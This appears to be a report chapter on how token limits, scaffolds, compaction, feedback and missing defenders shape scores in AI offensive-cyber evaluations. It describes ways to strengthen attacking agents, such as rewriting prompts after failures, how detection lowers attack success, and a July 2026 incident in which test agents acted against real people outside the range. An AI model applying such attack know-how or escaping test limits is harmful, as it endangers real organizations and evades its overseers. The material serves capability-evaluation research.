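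### Why a token limit hides ability

An agent that hits its token limit may have been stuck or one command away from success, and it gets the same score either way. To tell the difference, evaluators can run the agent with a large budget and record how many tokens each successful run used. They can use these records to calculate how many runs would have succeeded under any smaller limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, recommends publishing the resulting curve of success rate against budget instead of a single score. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the final score is only a lower bound on what the agent could achieve with more compute.

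The lower end of such a curve may slightly understate what agents can do on a small budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) used this method without telling its agents about the budget. An agent told that it had few tokens left might have skipped slow checks and finished sooner.

Token limits affect the longest tasks first. AISI looked at 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, and found the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each one. That number was roughly proportional to the time a human takes, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. A 20-hour task would therefore need about 8 to 20 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. AISI also gives rough examples of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. These imply a much steeper rise than its formula, so they are not a safe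 basis for choosing a budget.

A token limit that is generous for one-hour tasks can make a 20-hour task impossible. No model in AISI's tests finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI's usual limit for narrow tasks is one-twelfth of that, so no model would have finished under it.

Some evaluators avoid choosing a budget by reporting the score at which performance levels off as compute increases. METR (2026) points out that this score doesn't exist if performance never levels off.

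### The study by AISI and Irregular

Until late 2025, modest compute limits had little effect on test results. Many models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly raised the cost. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, found that this was no longer true. AISI and Irregular each tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of their private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns of the agent's loop.

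The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(budget)

Here b is the gain from each doubling of the budget. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 percentage points over about 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points per doubling. Gaining another 25 points at that rate would take 1.25 billion tokens.

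Newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones did in the same type of scaffold, which suggests that the ability to use extra tokens depends at least partly on the model. But the study had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and at most $60, while Irregular's ranged from under $1 to nearly $100.

### Where extra tokens help

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by Jessica McFadyen and colleagues at AISI, tested whether the same pattern holds outside hacking. The researchers tested six Claude and GPT models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Each model attempted each task ten times in the same simple scaffold, with context compaction, and could submit more than one answer. The study also reused AISI's results on 71 capture-the-flag tasks and The Last Ones.

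The table shows the average gain for the five main benchmarks when the limit rose from the top of the range typical of published evaluations to the study's own limit. The last column gives the average gain per doubling of the limit.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Tokens per run | Average gain, in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
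| TerminalBench | Work on a command line | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

TerminalBench shows a small total gain because its usual budget was already close to the study's limit. It gained almost as much per doubling of the budget as FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving when they ran out of tokens. The two largest gains in the table are uncertain, with margins of error of 10 to 11 points.

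Extra tokens made almost no difference on HealthBench, even with a budget more than 600 times as large. AISI suggests that agents benefit most when they can check their own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. A model answering a medical question without tools has little to check its answer against. But this can't be the whole explanation, because models also had no tools on Humanity's Last Exam and gained 8.3 points there, even without feedback on whether their answers were right.

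The cyber results showed the most room for improvement. All ten models tested on the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, as were three of the five tested on The Last Ones at 100 million. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stalled at a low score and the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had leveled off at a high one. Part of Mythos Preview's plateau is unavoidable, because a run that has completed all 32 milestones cannot raise the average further.

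### One long run or several short ones

An evaluator can also split a large budget across several separate attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that used the same total number of tokens, counting a success if any of the ten solved the task. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the budget raised the success rate from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, it added only about three percentage points, and only when the total budget was close to the study's limit. With smaller budgets, the short runs ended before they could make much progress.

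On The Last Ones, ten runs of 10 million tokens each would probably all fail, because no model has finished with less than 30 million. Two runs of 50 million might do better than one of 100 million, depending on how often an agent that is stuck at 50 million recovers with more tokens.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that splitting a token budget into a few sessions can work better than using one long session or many short ones. On a shape-packing puzzle, dividing 100 million tokens into three sessions beat a single long session by 264 Elo points and ten short sessions by 355. On the standard Elo scale, those leads correspond to winning about 82% and 89% of comparisons. The study also found that, once an agent has compacted its context a few times, continuing the run improves results no faster than making independent new attempts. Starting over on a cyber range sets an agent back more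 than starting over on a puzzle, though, because the agent loses its passwords and its access to other machines.

### Larger budgets and the pace of progress

Small budgets shorten time horizons because they cut off long tasks. AISI found that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's 80% horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, and the best models' from about 2 hours to 14. In work by Lyptus Research, GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget went from 2 million to 10 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

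Progress also looks faster at larger token budgets, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. For models from the year before July 2026, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every five months at the smaller budget, they would double about every three months at the larger one. In a year, they would grow fivefold at the smaller budget and 14-fold at the larger.

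The 14-hour figure is much less certain than the direction of the change. In May, AISI could not calculate horizons without the lower limit. The July estimates come from a fitting method that penalizes extreme curves. This method can produce a finite horizon even when a model solves nearly every task, but the result then depends partly on how strong the penalty is.

With a token budget 20 times as large, the best models' horizon grew only about sevenfold. By AISI's formula, it would have grown at least 20-fold if a lack of tokens had been the only obstacle, so the models must fail many long tasks for other reasons.

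### What a large budget costs

A score at 100 million tokens measures what someone could do if they were willing to pay for that many. It overstates what a casual user is likely to achieve, although the tokens often cost less than the number suggests.

In April, the writer Drew Breunig put the cost of one Mythos Preview run on The Last Ones at $12,500. Crosley (2026), in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, explains that this figure assumes all 100 million tokens are charged at $125 per million, the rate for text the model writes. Most of the tokens in a long run are text that the model rereads before each action, and developers charge far less for those. AISI's price of about $85 for an Opus 4.6 run comes to $0.85 per million tokens. Mythos Preview's list prices were five times those of Opus 4.6, so a full run would have cost roughly $425.

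Prices have since fallen. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, that model costs $8 per million tokens of new input, $40 per million tokens of output and $0.20 per million tokens reread from a stored copy. A run of 100 million tokens would cost about $91 if 95 million were reread, 4 million were new input and 1 million were output. Pricing every token as output would give $4,000. But an attacker couldn't simply buy such a run, because Anthropic redirects many cybersecurity requests to less capable models.

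More spending helps with some kinds of security work more than others. Kassianik and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on Cybench's hacking challenges and on questions about past attacks that a defender would answer by searching security logs. Raising the spending limit from $0.80 to $2.10 per attempt increased the model's success rate on the hacking challenges from 76% to 86%. On the defensive questions, doubling the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Larger budgets might help attackers more than defenders, but one model on two benchmarks is weak evidence.

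### Cost per success

Because attackers can often try again after a failure, Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting the expected cost per success:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes

The cost per success equals the average cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. In one of Irregular's challenges, a model had to exploit a misused encryption scheme. It succeeded in 1.7% of attempts at an average cost of $3.81 each, or $224 per success. In another, it had to exploit a known vulnerability and move between machines. The successful attempts cost $7.15 each, but 96% of attempts failed, many of them after using up their whole budget. Including the failures, the cost per success was $965.

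The token limit affects this figure in two ways. A higher limit allows more runs to succeed, but it also makes every failure more expensive. Suppose an agent makes ten runs at $1 per million tokens. Given enough tokens, four would succeed, after using 35, 45, 50 and 90 million, and the other six never would.

| Token limit per run | Successful runs | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
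| 30 million | 0 | $300 | No successes |
| 40 million | 1 | $395 | $395 |
| 50 million | 3 | $480 | $160 |
| 100 million | 4 | $820 | $205 |
| 200 million | 4 | $1,420 | $355 |

The cost per success is lowest at a limit of 50 million tokens. Raising the limit to 100 million adds one more success for $340, which is more than the earlier ones cost on average. Above 100 million, all the extra spending is on runs that will never succeed. AISI and Irregular also found that the cost per success fell and then rose on their difficult tasks as the limit increased.

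An attacker would use the fewest tokens per success by stopping each run at 50 million tokens and starting again. An evaluator trying to find the limits of a model's ability needs a larger budget, because stopping there would give a success rate of 30% and miss the fourth success.

Returns can diminish quickly as the spending limit rises. Kassianik and colleagues report that DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $1.03 per solved challenge under the lower limit and $1.45 under the higher one. Both figures appear to be three times too high, because they divide the cost of three attempts at every challenge by the average number solved in one attempt at each. Otherwise, Opus 4.8 would have spent more per attempt than its limit allowed. The corrected figures are about $0.34 and $0.48. Each additional success under the higher limit cost about $1.53, more than four times the average under the lower limit.

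Cost per success is also only as reliable as the success rate used to calculate it. Mythos Preview completed three of its ten runs at $425 per run, which implies about $1,400 per success. But that score is compatible with success rates from 7% to 65%, so the true cost could be from about $650 to $6,400. If a model never succeeds, an evaluator can report only the total spent on attempts. Irregular notes that failing after $10,000 of attempts means far more than failing after $2.

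### Whether a human expert is cheaper

After AISI published Mythos Preview's first results, Bowley's *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* argued that a human expert could complete The Last Ones for less than the model. Bowley estimated that the model cost about $880 per run, or $2,900 to $3,500 per successful run. An expert would charge $1,750 to $2,625 for 14 hours of work at $125 to $190 an hour.

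The $880 estimate is probably too high. Bowley started from an Opus 4.6 run that cost about $80, multiplied that by five for Mythos Preview's higher price, and roughly doubled it because the later steps need more tokens. But the Opus run had already used the full 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview had the same limit, so it could not have used more. Without the doubling, a run costs about $400. The human estimate may be too low, since AISI now gives 20 hours for the range.

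| Who does the work | Assumptions | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | $880 per run, 3 of 10 finished | About $2,900 |
| Mythos Preview, April | $425 per run, 3 of 10 finished | About $1,400 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | $425 per run, 6 of 10 finished | About $700 |
| Human expert | 14 hours | $1,750 to $2,625 |
| Human expert | 20 hours | $2,500 to $3,800 |

The April comparison was inconclusive because it had so few runs. More recent results are much less favorable to the human. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the harder Zero Energy range in all 12 runs at a median cost of $168, about the cost of an hour of an expert's time at Bowley's rates.

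Results from software tasks also suggest that agents cost much less than humans. *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting less affordable* uses METR's data to estimate that successful runs on tasks near a model's 50% horizon cost about 3% of what a human would charge, with no upward trend in newer models. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord had found some evidence that the hourly cost was rising. He calculated this cost by dividing the budget per task that a model needed to reach its full horizon by the length of that horizon. According to the later analysis, this method overstates the cost of shorter tasks because much of the budget goes to tasks well beyond the horizon. By Ord's method, GPT-5 needs a budget of more than $10 for tasks of one to two hours, but its successful runs on such tasks had a median cost of $1.29.

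The 3% figure excludes failed runs, which made a very large difference in Irregular's second challenge. Excluding them should matter less here, because a model succeeds about half the time at its 50% horizon. If failed runs cost as much as successful ones, including them would double the figure to 6%.

These comparisons all leave out the cost of building a scaffold and checking the agent's work, so they make agents look somewhat cheaper than they are. An expert's fee is also the wrong benchmark for some attackers, because a criminal with no hacking skills may not know any expert willing to break the law. Irregular's main concern is that AI could let such people attack many targets at once.

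## How scaffolds, prompts and feedback change the result

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 reached a target on 3 of 40 simulated networks when it typed its own commands, and on 37 of 40 when specialized software carried out its plans. Other scaffold changes have made almost no difference. A score can therefore greatly understate what a model could do with better software, or overstate what it can do alone.

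Small effects also matter in a long chain. By the p^n formula, a scaffold that raises the success rate per milestone from 96% to 98% increases the chance of finishing 32 milestones from 27% to 52%. Most scaffold comparisons use shorter tasks, where this improvement would be hard to detect.

### The action loop

Before each action, METR's Triframe scaffold has one copy of the model suggest a strategy, several others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. It then runs only the highest-rated action. This could raise the success rate per step by filtering out bad commands, but it uses more tokens than the simple ReAct loop that AISI used on The Last Ones.

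METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares two agent loops, ReAct and Triframe, with two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The commercial agents have much longer prompts and tell the model to keep to-do lists on long tasks. METR repeatedly drew random samples from its results and recalculated the time horizons. Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, almost exactly a tie. GPT-5 had a longer horizon in Codex than in Triframe in 14.5% of the samples, which favors Triframe but is not statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

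The products may have done no better because people mostly use them interactively, while METR's tests provide no human to consult. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering more help, although there was no user to reply. To-do lists could also make it harder for a model to recover from a poor approach. In one run, Opus 4.5 reached the last step of its four-step plan, identified its solution as poor and submitted it anyway.

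Scaffolds that produce similar scores can use very different numbers of tokens. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that switching scaffolds changed a model's pass rate by at most eight percentage points, but changed the tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40. Under a tight token limit, a wasteful scaffold would also lower the score.

### Tools

Tools determine what an agent can do in one action and what it sees afterwards. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran the same models in a general-purpose scaffold and in scaffolds designed for particular benchmarks. The specialized scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on a set of software repair tasks. The general scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

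The best tools also depend on the model. On a test of web browsing, Claude models did better with one browser tool and OpenAI models with another, so an evaluator who used only one tool would have favored one company's models. Claude Code, which made no difference in METR's tests, nearly doubled Opus 4.5's accuracy on CORE-Bench compared with the benchmark's own scaffold.

Faults in a scaffold can raise or lower scores. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents on three benchmarks met an obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in about 40% of failed tasks, though the obstacle did not necessarily cause the failure. One scaffold contained examples from the test itself, which could have inflated its scores. The researchers discovered this only after paying for the runs, which they then excluded.

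### Summaries of earlier work

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen and colleagues had each model summarize its own earlier work, a step called compaction, whenever a run's record passed 130,000 tokens. That limit was about 65% of the smallest context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once).

*CompAct-Bench* (2026) measures how much compaction harms the later steps of a run. It takes successful runs, compacts the record partway through and has the agent finish the task from there. The best model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded 68.5% of the time, and the average was 56.7%. Compaction may not have caused every failure, because an agent that succeeded once might have failed on a second try even with the full record.

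*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found less damage from compaction. The study kept the scaffold fixed and tested five compaction methods with three models on long programming and research tasks. For the two models with context windows of a million tokens, compacting earlier or later made no measurable difference. GPT-5.3-Codex, which had the smallest window, did worse on one benchmark when compaction started earlier, and perhaps on a second. No method beat the default, in which the model writes its own summary. Methods that discarded more text lowered some models' scores by up to 20 points and didn't affect others.

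Agents on programming tasks can reread their files, which may limit the harm from forgetting. On a cyber range, a password the agent has forgotten may still be on the machine where the agent found it, but the agent has to remember to look there.

Summaries can cause problems even when they preserve the facts. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) compared the next actions agents chose from a summary with those they chose from the original record. Recent events had less influence on an agent's choice when the agent saw them only in the summary. An agent might then know every relevant password and still repeat an approach that had just failed.

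Compaction can also raise a score improperly. On one benchmark, the first summary dropped an average of about a third of the rules against cheating, and later summaries dropped more. An agent may then unknowingly break a rule that is no longer in its record.

Developers can train models to handle compaction. In *CompactionRL* (2026), a model trained with compaction and a window of 80,000 tokens outperformed one trained without compaction and with a window twice as large. A model may therefore score poorly with compaction because it has had too little training with it, which further training could fix.

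### Several agents with different roles

Some scaffolds divide the work among a planner, an agent that acts and another that reviews progress. The reviewer might catch a mistake before the acting agent builds on it, which would help recovery. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared this design with ReAct and with a simpler one that writes a plan and then carries it out. Five models answered 139 questions that required research, file reading and several steps of reasoning, with three attempts at each.

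The largest gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. GPT-5.5's gaps were only 4 to 6 points, and these may be due to chance, because the best of three equally good scaffolds will usually beat the worst by a few points. Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but among the Claude models, the most capable one gained the most from a better scaffold on the harder questions.

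The structured scaffolds recovered from errors more often than ReAct on those questions, while making fewer tool calls. But ReAct had a different set of tools, so the loop may not explain the whole difference. A software fault also interrupted many of Opus's runs. The 28-point gap excludes those runs, and it drops to 14 points if they are counted as failures. Starace also turned off the models' extended reasoning, which might otherwise have done some of the planning and checking.

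### Software that carries out a plan

Incalmo, a research system from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, changes the agent's job more than any of these designs does. The model chooses a high-level task, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and conventional software translates the task into commands and runs them. The system also stores findings about the network in a database, so the model does not have to search a long record for old details. Another component suggests possible routes to a target.

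*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) tested its system on 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, with five attempts at each. A network counted as a success if the system obtained at least one important target in any attempt.

| Result with Claude Sonnet 4 | Command line and expert-written prompt | Incalmo |
|---|---|---|
| Networks with at least one success in five attempts | 3 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
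| Networks with five successes in five attempts | 0 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Networks where the attempts together obtained every target | 0 of 40 | 9 of 40 |

The researchers then removed parts of the system to see which mattered. When the ten models had to choose from 19 small, predefined actions instead of the high-level tasks, none succeeded on any of ten networks. Removing the models' access to the database and route suggestions did less harm: they succeeded on one to five fewer networks. When Sonnet 3.5 had to carry out every high-level task itself, it failed on all three networks tested.

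Incalmo's score overstates what the model can do alone, because conventional software does much of the technical work. The score is more relevant to an attacker who has a tool like Incalmo, but it may not apply to other networks. Anthropic notes that the developers built some of the tools with these test scenarios in mind, and that an attacker would need new tools to threaten real networks.

Newer models need less of this help. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, reports tests of models on Incalmo's networks with only an ordinary command line. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on some of the networks, but no model succeeded on five others. One of its successes was on a 30-machine design on which every earlier model had failed without Incalmo. With Incalmo, even the small, older Claude Haiku 3.5 had obtained a target on a network of that design. Tests with specialized software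 can therefore give early warning of what later models will do without it. By December 2026, the models that solved Zero Energy were building and repairing their own tools.

### Prompts and learning from failure

A prompt can lower a score by making the agent too cautious. Kapoor and colleagues found that an instruction not to guess led some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, to withhold answers even when they had found the right information. In the same test, the benchmark's instructions were to leave the answer blank when unsure, while the scaffold's were to record uncertainty in a different way. Some agents lost credit because they wrote an explanation instead of leaving the answer blank.

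Attackers can also improve their prompts between attempts. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) studied how much an attacker could improve an agent with eight hours of computing on an advanced AI chip, at a cost of less than $36. They tested an agent using Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, now an old model, on 36 capture-the-flag tasks from a competition for high school students. It initially solved 58% of them in a single attempt.

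The most effective method had the model read the record of its last failure and rewrite its prompt before trying again. At best, this and other methods raised the score by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%. Part of that gain came from the extra attempts, because the higher score counts a task as solved if any attempt works. But rewriting the prompt also beat retrying with the original one.

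Two other methods improved the agent before the attack. In one, the model redesigned its own workflow and kept the versions that did best on practice tasks. In the other, researchers trained the model on 33 of its own successful runs. Training improved its results on new tasks, but too much training made its attempts more alike and reduced the benefit of trying repeatedly.

Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that an attacker can reset or copy, such as a program on their own computer, from those that change after each attempt, such as a login page that locks the account. Cyber ranges reset between runs, so gains from rewriting prompts on a range would overstate what an attacker could achieve on a live network. Workflow changes and training would still help, because the attacker can do both in advance.

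### Resubmission and feedback

Many tests accept only one answer, but McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 per run. A run ended early if the agent gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. In half the runs, the agent learned after each submission whether its answer was right or, on HealthBench, what partial score it received. In the other half, it learned only that its answer had been saved.

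The table shows how many percentage points the success rate rose after the first submission.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |

Feedback had a statistically significant effect on eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, 98% of runs without feedback ended because the agent kept repeating an answer. Feedback that an answer was wrong gave the agent a reason to keep searching.

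The gains without feedback are larger than a user would see, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, and a user would not know which one to choose. Success rates were lower on most benchmarks when only the first or last answer counted. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where agents often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

Telling an agent whether its answer is correct inflates its score if nobody could tell it that in the situation the test represents. This feedback also lets the agent guess by elimination. An agent that has narrowed a question down to ten equally likely answers has a 10% chance of succeeding with one submission and is certain to succeed with ten.

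Hacking often provides its own feedback, so withholding it in a test would make the agent look less capable than it is. AISI told agents in its cyber tests whether they had completed the whole task but gave them no extra feedback on partial progress. This is reasonably close to a real attack, although a real intruder may not know whether a stolen database is the valuable one. AISI did not run the cyber tests without the completion feedback, so its effect is unknown.

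Agents also seem to benefit from checking their own work without outside help. Kapoor and colleagues found that, on three benchmarks, agents that took steps to verify their results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. Verification may not have caused the success, because agents may have more opportunity to check their work on easier tasks.

### Ranking models and ranking systems

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) examines whether scores from particular scaffolds show which model is better in general. It defines reliability as the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences. On the nine benchmarks from Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard, reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking combinations of model and scaffold, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the models themselves.

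More tasks cannot fully solve this problem. With unlimited tasks on one benchmark, the reliability of a model ranking would still be at most:

V / (V + W/n)

Here V is the variation from lasting differences between models, W is the variation from some models suiting some scaffolds better than others, and n is the number of scaffolds. If V and W are equal, the limit is 0.5 with one scaffold, 0.67 with two and 0.8 with four. In the leaderboard's data, an unlimited number of tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.1.

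The estimates are uncertain because each of the nine benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds, and none was a cyber range. But the ranking from any range that uses a single scaffold might also change in another scaffold, however many runs the evaluator makes.

### Which failures to fix

METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines sort an agent's failures by how easily someone could fix them. Evaluators first improve the agent on practice tasks, then run the final test on different ones.

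| METR's term | Example | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious failure | The model refuses on ethical grounds, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Fix it and rerun or continue the task, or count the run as a success |
| Real failure | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Count it as a failure, after trying to fix such problems on the practice tasks |
| Tradeoff | The model's summaries are too short and omit something important | Either fix it as if it were spurious, or count it as a failure after trying to fix such problems on the practice tasks |

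METR corrects spurious failures because a determined user could remove them with a little training or a better scaffold. GPT-5's offers of help to a nonexistent user would count as spurious. Under the guidelines, so does lacking a fact that would help on every task, such as how a tool works, because it is easy to supply, but needing a hint about one particular task is a real failure. Counting an interrupted run as a success may overstate the model's ability, because the agent might have failed later. Rerunning the task avoids that problem.

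In its guidelines, METR also asks evaluators to read every failed run and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. METR described its advice as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation using it.

METR listed the difficulty of compressing a long task into a limited context as a real failure, but *CompactionRL* suggests that training can reduce it. Later researchers have extended the guidelines. Wei and colleagues recommend increasing the number of attempts and actions until the score stops rising, and showing that it has stopped. Hardy and colleagues recommend testing a model with several scaffolds before making any general claim about it. Kapoor and colleagues used language models to search 1,634 records for faults and shortcuts, which would take people far longer.

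Uneven tuning remains a problem when comparing models. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its original time-horizon study and less on the others. Extra work on one model can make it look better than another that would have improved just as much with the same tuning.

### What a report needs to state

Two scores are comparable only if the evaluators used the same conditions or a reader can judge the effect of the differences. A report therefore needs to give at least these details.

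| Detail | What the reader needs to know |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, its reasoning settings and whether its safeguards were active |
| Scaffold | The loop, prompts and tools, including any work done by conventional software |
| Memory | The context limit, the compaction method and the point at which compaction starts |
| Budget | The limits on tokens, actions and time, and whether the agent knew about them |
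| Feedback | Whether the agent learned that an answer was right or a milestone complete |
| Submissions | How many answers the agent could give, and whether the first, last or best one counted |
| Attempts | The number of runs, what reset between them and whether the agent could learn from earlier ones |
| Elicitation | The practice tasks, and the time spent improving the agent for each model |
| Corrections | Every run that the evaluator excluded, repeated, repaired or counted as a success despite a fault |

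## From an undefended test network to a real one

Range scores tend to overstate the chance of success against a working organization, because most ranges give the agent a foothold and a planted path, and nobody tries to stop it. The size of the overstatement is hard to estimate, because tests with defenders are few and small, and some real systems have turned out to be easy to enter.

### What a range leaves out

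| Typical range | Working organization | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent starts inside the network | The attacker must break in or buy access | Overstates |
| Designers plant weaknesses that form a complete path | There may be no complete path, though a large network has more places to look | Usually overstates |
| Nobody responds to the attack | Staff or software may block it | Overstates |
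| Noisy actions cost nothing | Noise can give the attacker away | Overstates |
| The run ends when the tokens run out | The attack may end when someone discovers it | Overstates, especially for slow agents |
| There is one fixed target | A criminal can look for an easier one | Understates |
| There are no employees to deceive | Employees may open a malicious file or reveal a password | Understates |

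Giving the agent a starting point inside the network can hide a serious weakness. In *AEGIS*, Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026) made agents find their own way into a 46-machine network built for a cyber defense exercise in Singapore. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 three times in each of two scaffolds. In Cochise, which is designed for hacking, the agent never got in, partly because it dismissed possible exploits based on version numbers without trying them. In OpenHands, a general coding scaffold, it got in every time but lost its connection eight times across the three runs. It broke in again after each loss instead of setting up a more stable connection, and never reached a second machine. Technical faults ended the runs after 2 to 5.5 hours. The model dates from September 2025, so newer agents may do much better.

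A range without people can hold an agent back. In one test described below, an agent sent 21 phishing emails, but the range had no simulated employees to open them.

Restrictions on internet access may also lower scores. AISI used to let agents use the open internet, as a real attacker could. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 range test in which some agents acted against real people and organizations outside the range. AISI says in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it has since tightened its controls. If the new controls block a tool that an attacker could download, later scores will understate what the agent could do.

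### How detection lowers the chance of success

Suppose an agent passes each of n milestones with probability p, and defenders catch it at each milestone with probability d. Its chance of finishing without being caught is:

(p(1 − d))^n = p^n × (1 − d)^n

The first factor is the chance of finishing the chain when nobody is watching. The second is the chance of going undetected throughout, which falls quickly as the chain gets longer.

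Detection can also end the retries that make a low success rate dangerous. The table starts from a 30% chance of finishing 32 milestones unwatched, the rate in Mythos Preview's first ten runs on The Last Ones. A failed milestone ends the run, and the agent can make up to five runs. In the last column, defenders who catch the agent once lock it out permanently.

| Chance of being caught at each milestone | Success in one run | Success within five runs if being caught ends only that run | Success within five runs if being caught ends all attempts |
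|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 83% | 83% |
| 1% | 22% | 71% | 51% |
| 2% | 16% | 57% | 33% |
| 5% | 6% | 26% | 9% |
| 10% | 1% | 5% | 1% |

If there is a 2% chance of being caught at each milestone, and being caught means a permanent lockout, even unlimited runs would raise the chance of success only to 34%, because every new attempt risks getting caught.

These figures assume that every organization is equally watchful, which understates the danger from an attacker with many possible targets. If half of all companies never noticed anything and the other half had a 4% chance of catching the agent at each milestone, the average would still be 2%. But within five runs, the agent would succeed against 49% of companies instead of 33%.

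A faster attacker also gives defenders less time to notice it. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4. If defenders had a 5% chance of discovering an intruder in each hour, a median-length run would go unnoticed 11% of the time for GPT-6 Astra and 45% for GPT-6.2 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, the figure would be 76%. The 5% figure is invented, and a slow, quiet attacker could face a lower hourly risk.

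### AI defenders on test networks

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, measured the effect of defenders by adding AI agents that secured the network, watched for intrusions and responded to them. They report in their summary that attackers captured 41% to 100% of the flags or machines without defenders and 0% to 55% with them.

Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker in every defended run. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that organizations can run on their own computers. Two of the four networks came from MHBench, the collection used to test Incalmo, and runs on them lasted 60 minutes. The other two came from professional training exercises by the company CYBER RANGES, and runs on them had no fixed time limit.

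| Network | Defense | What the attacker captured |
|---|---|---|
| Small MHBench network | None | 6 of 6 flags |
| Small MHBench network | One machine defended | 4 of 6 flags |
| Small MHBench network | All machines defended | No flags |
| Large MHBench network | None | 20 of 30 flags |
| Large MHBench network | One machine defended | 18 to 21 of 30 flags |
| Large MHBench network | All machines defended | No flags |
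| Company network | None | 11 machines in 4 hours 11 minutes |
| Company network | Opus 4.6 | 6 machines in 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Company network | alias2-mini | 11 machines in 4 hours 45 minutes |
| Two-organization network | None | 16 machines in about 48 hours, over five sessions |
| Two-organization network | Opus 4.6 | No machines in 6 hours 53 minutes |
| Two-organization network | alias2-mini | No machines in 4 hours 39 minutes |

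The 55% figure appears to come from the company network, where the attacker captured 6 machines instead of 11. It still won because it gained control of the system that manages the network's user accounts. The Opus defender had changed the passwords but left the monitoring software on its factory settings. The attacker logged in to that software and found a new administrator password in the records of the defender's commands.

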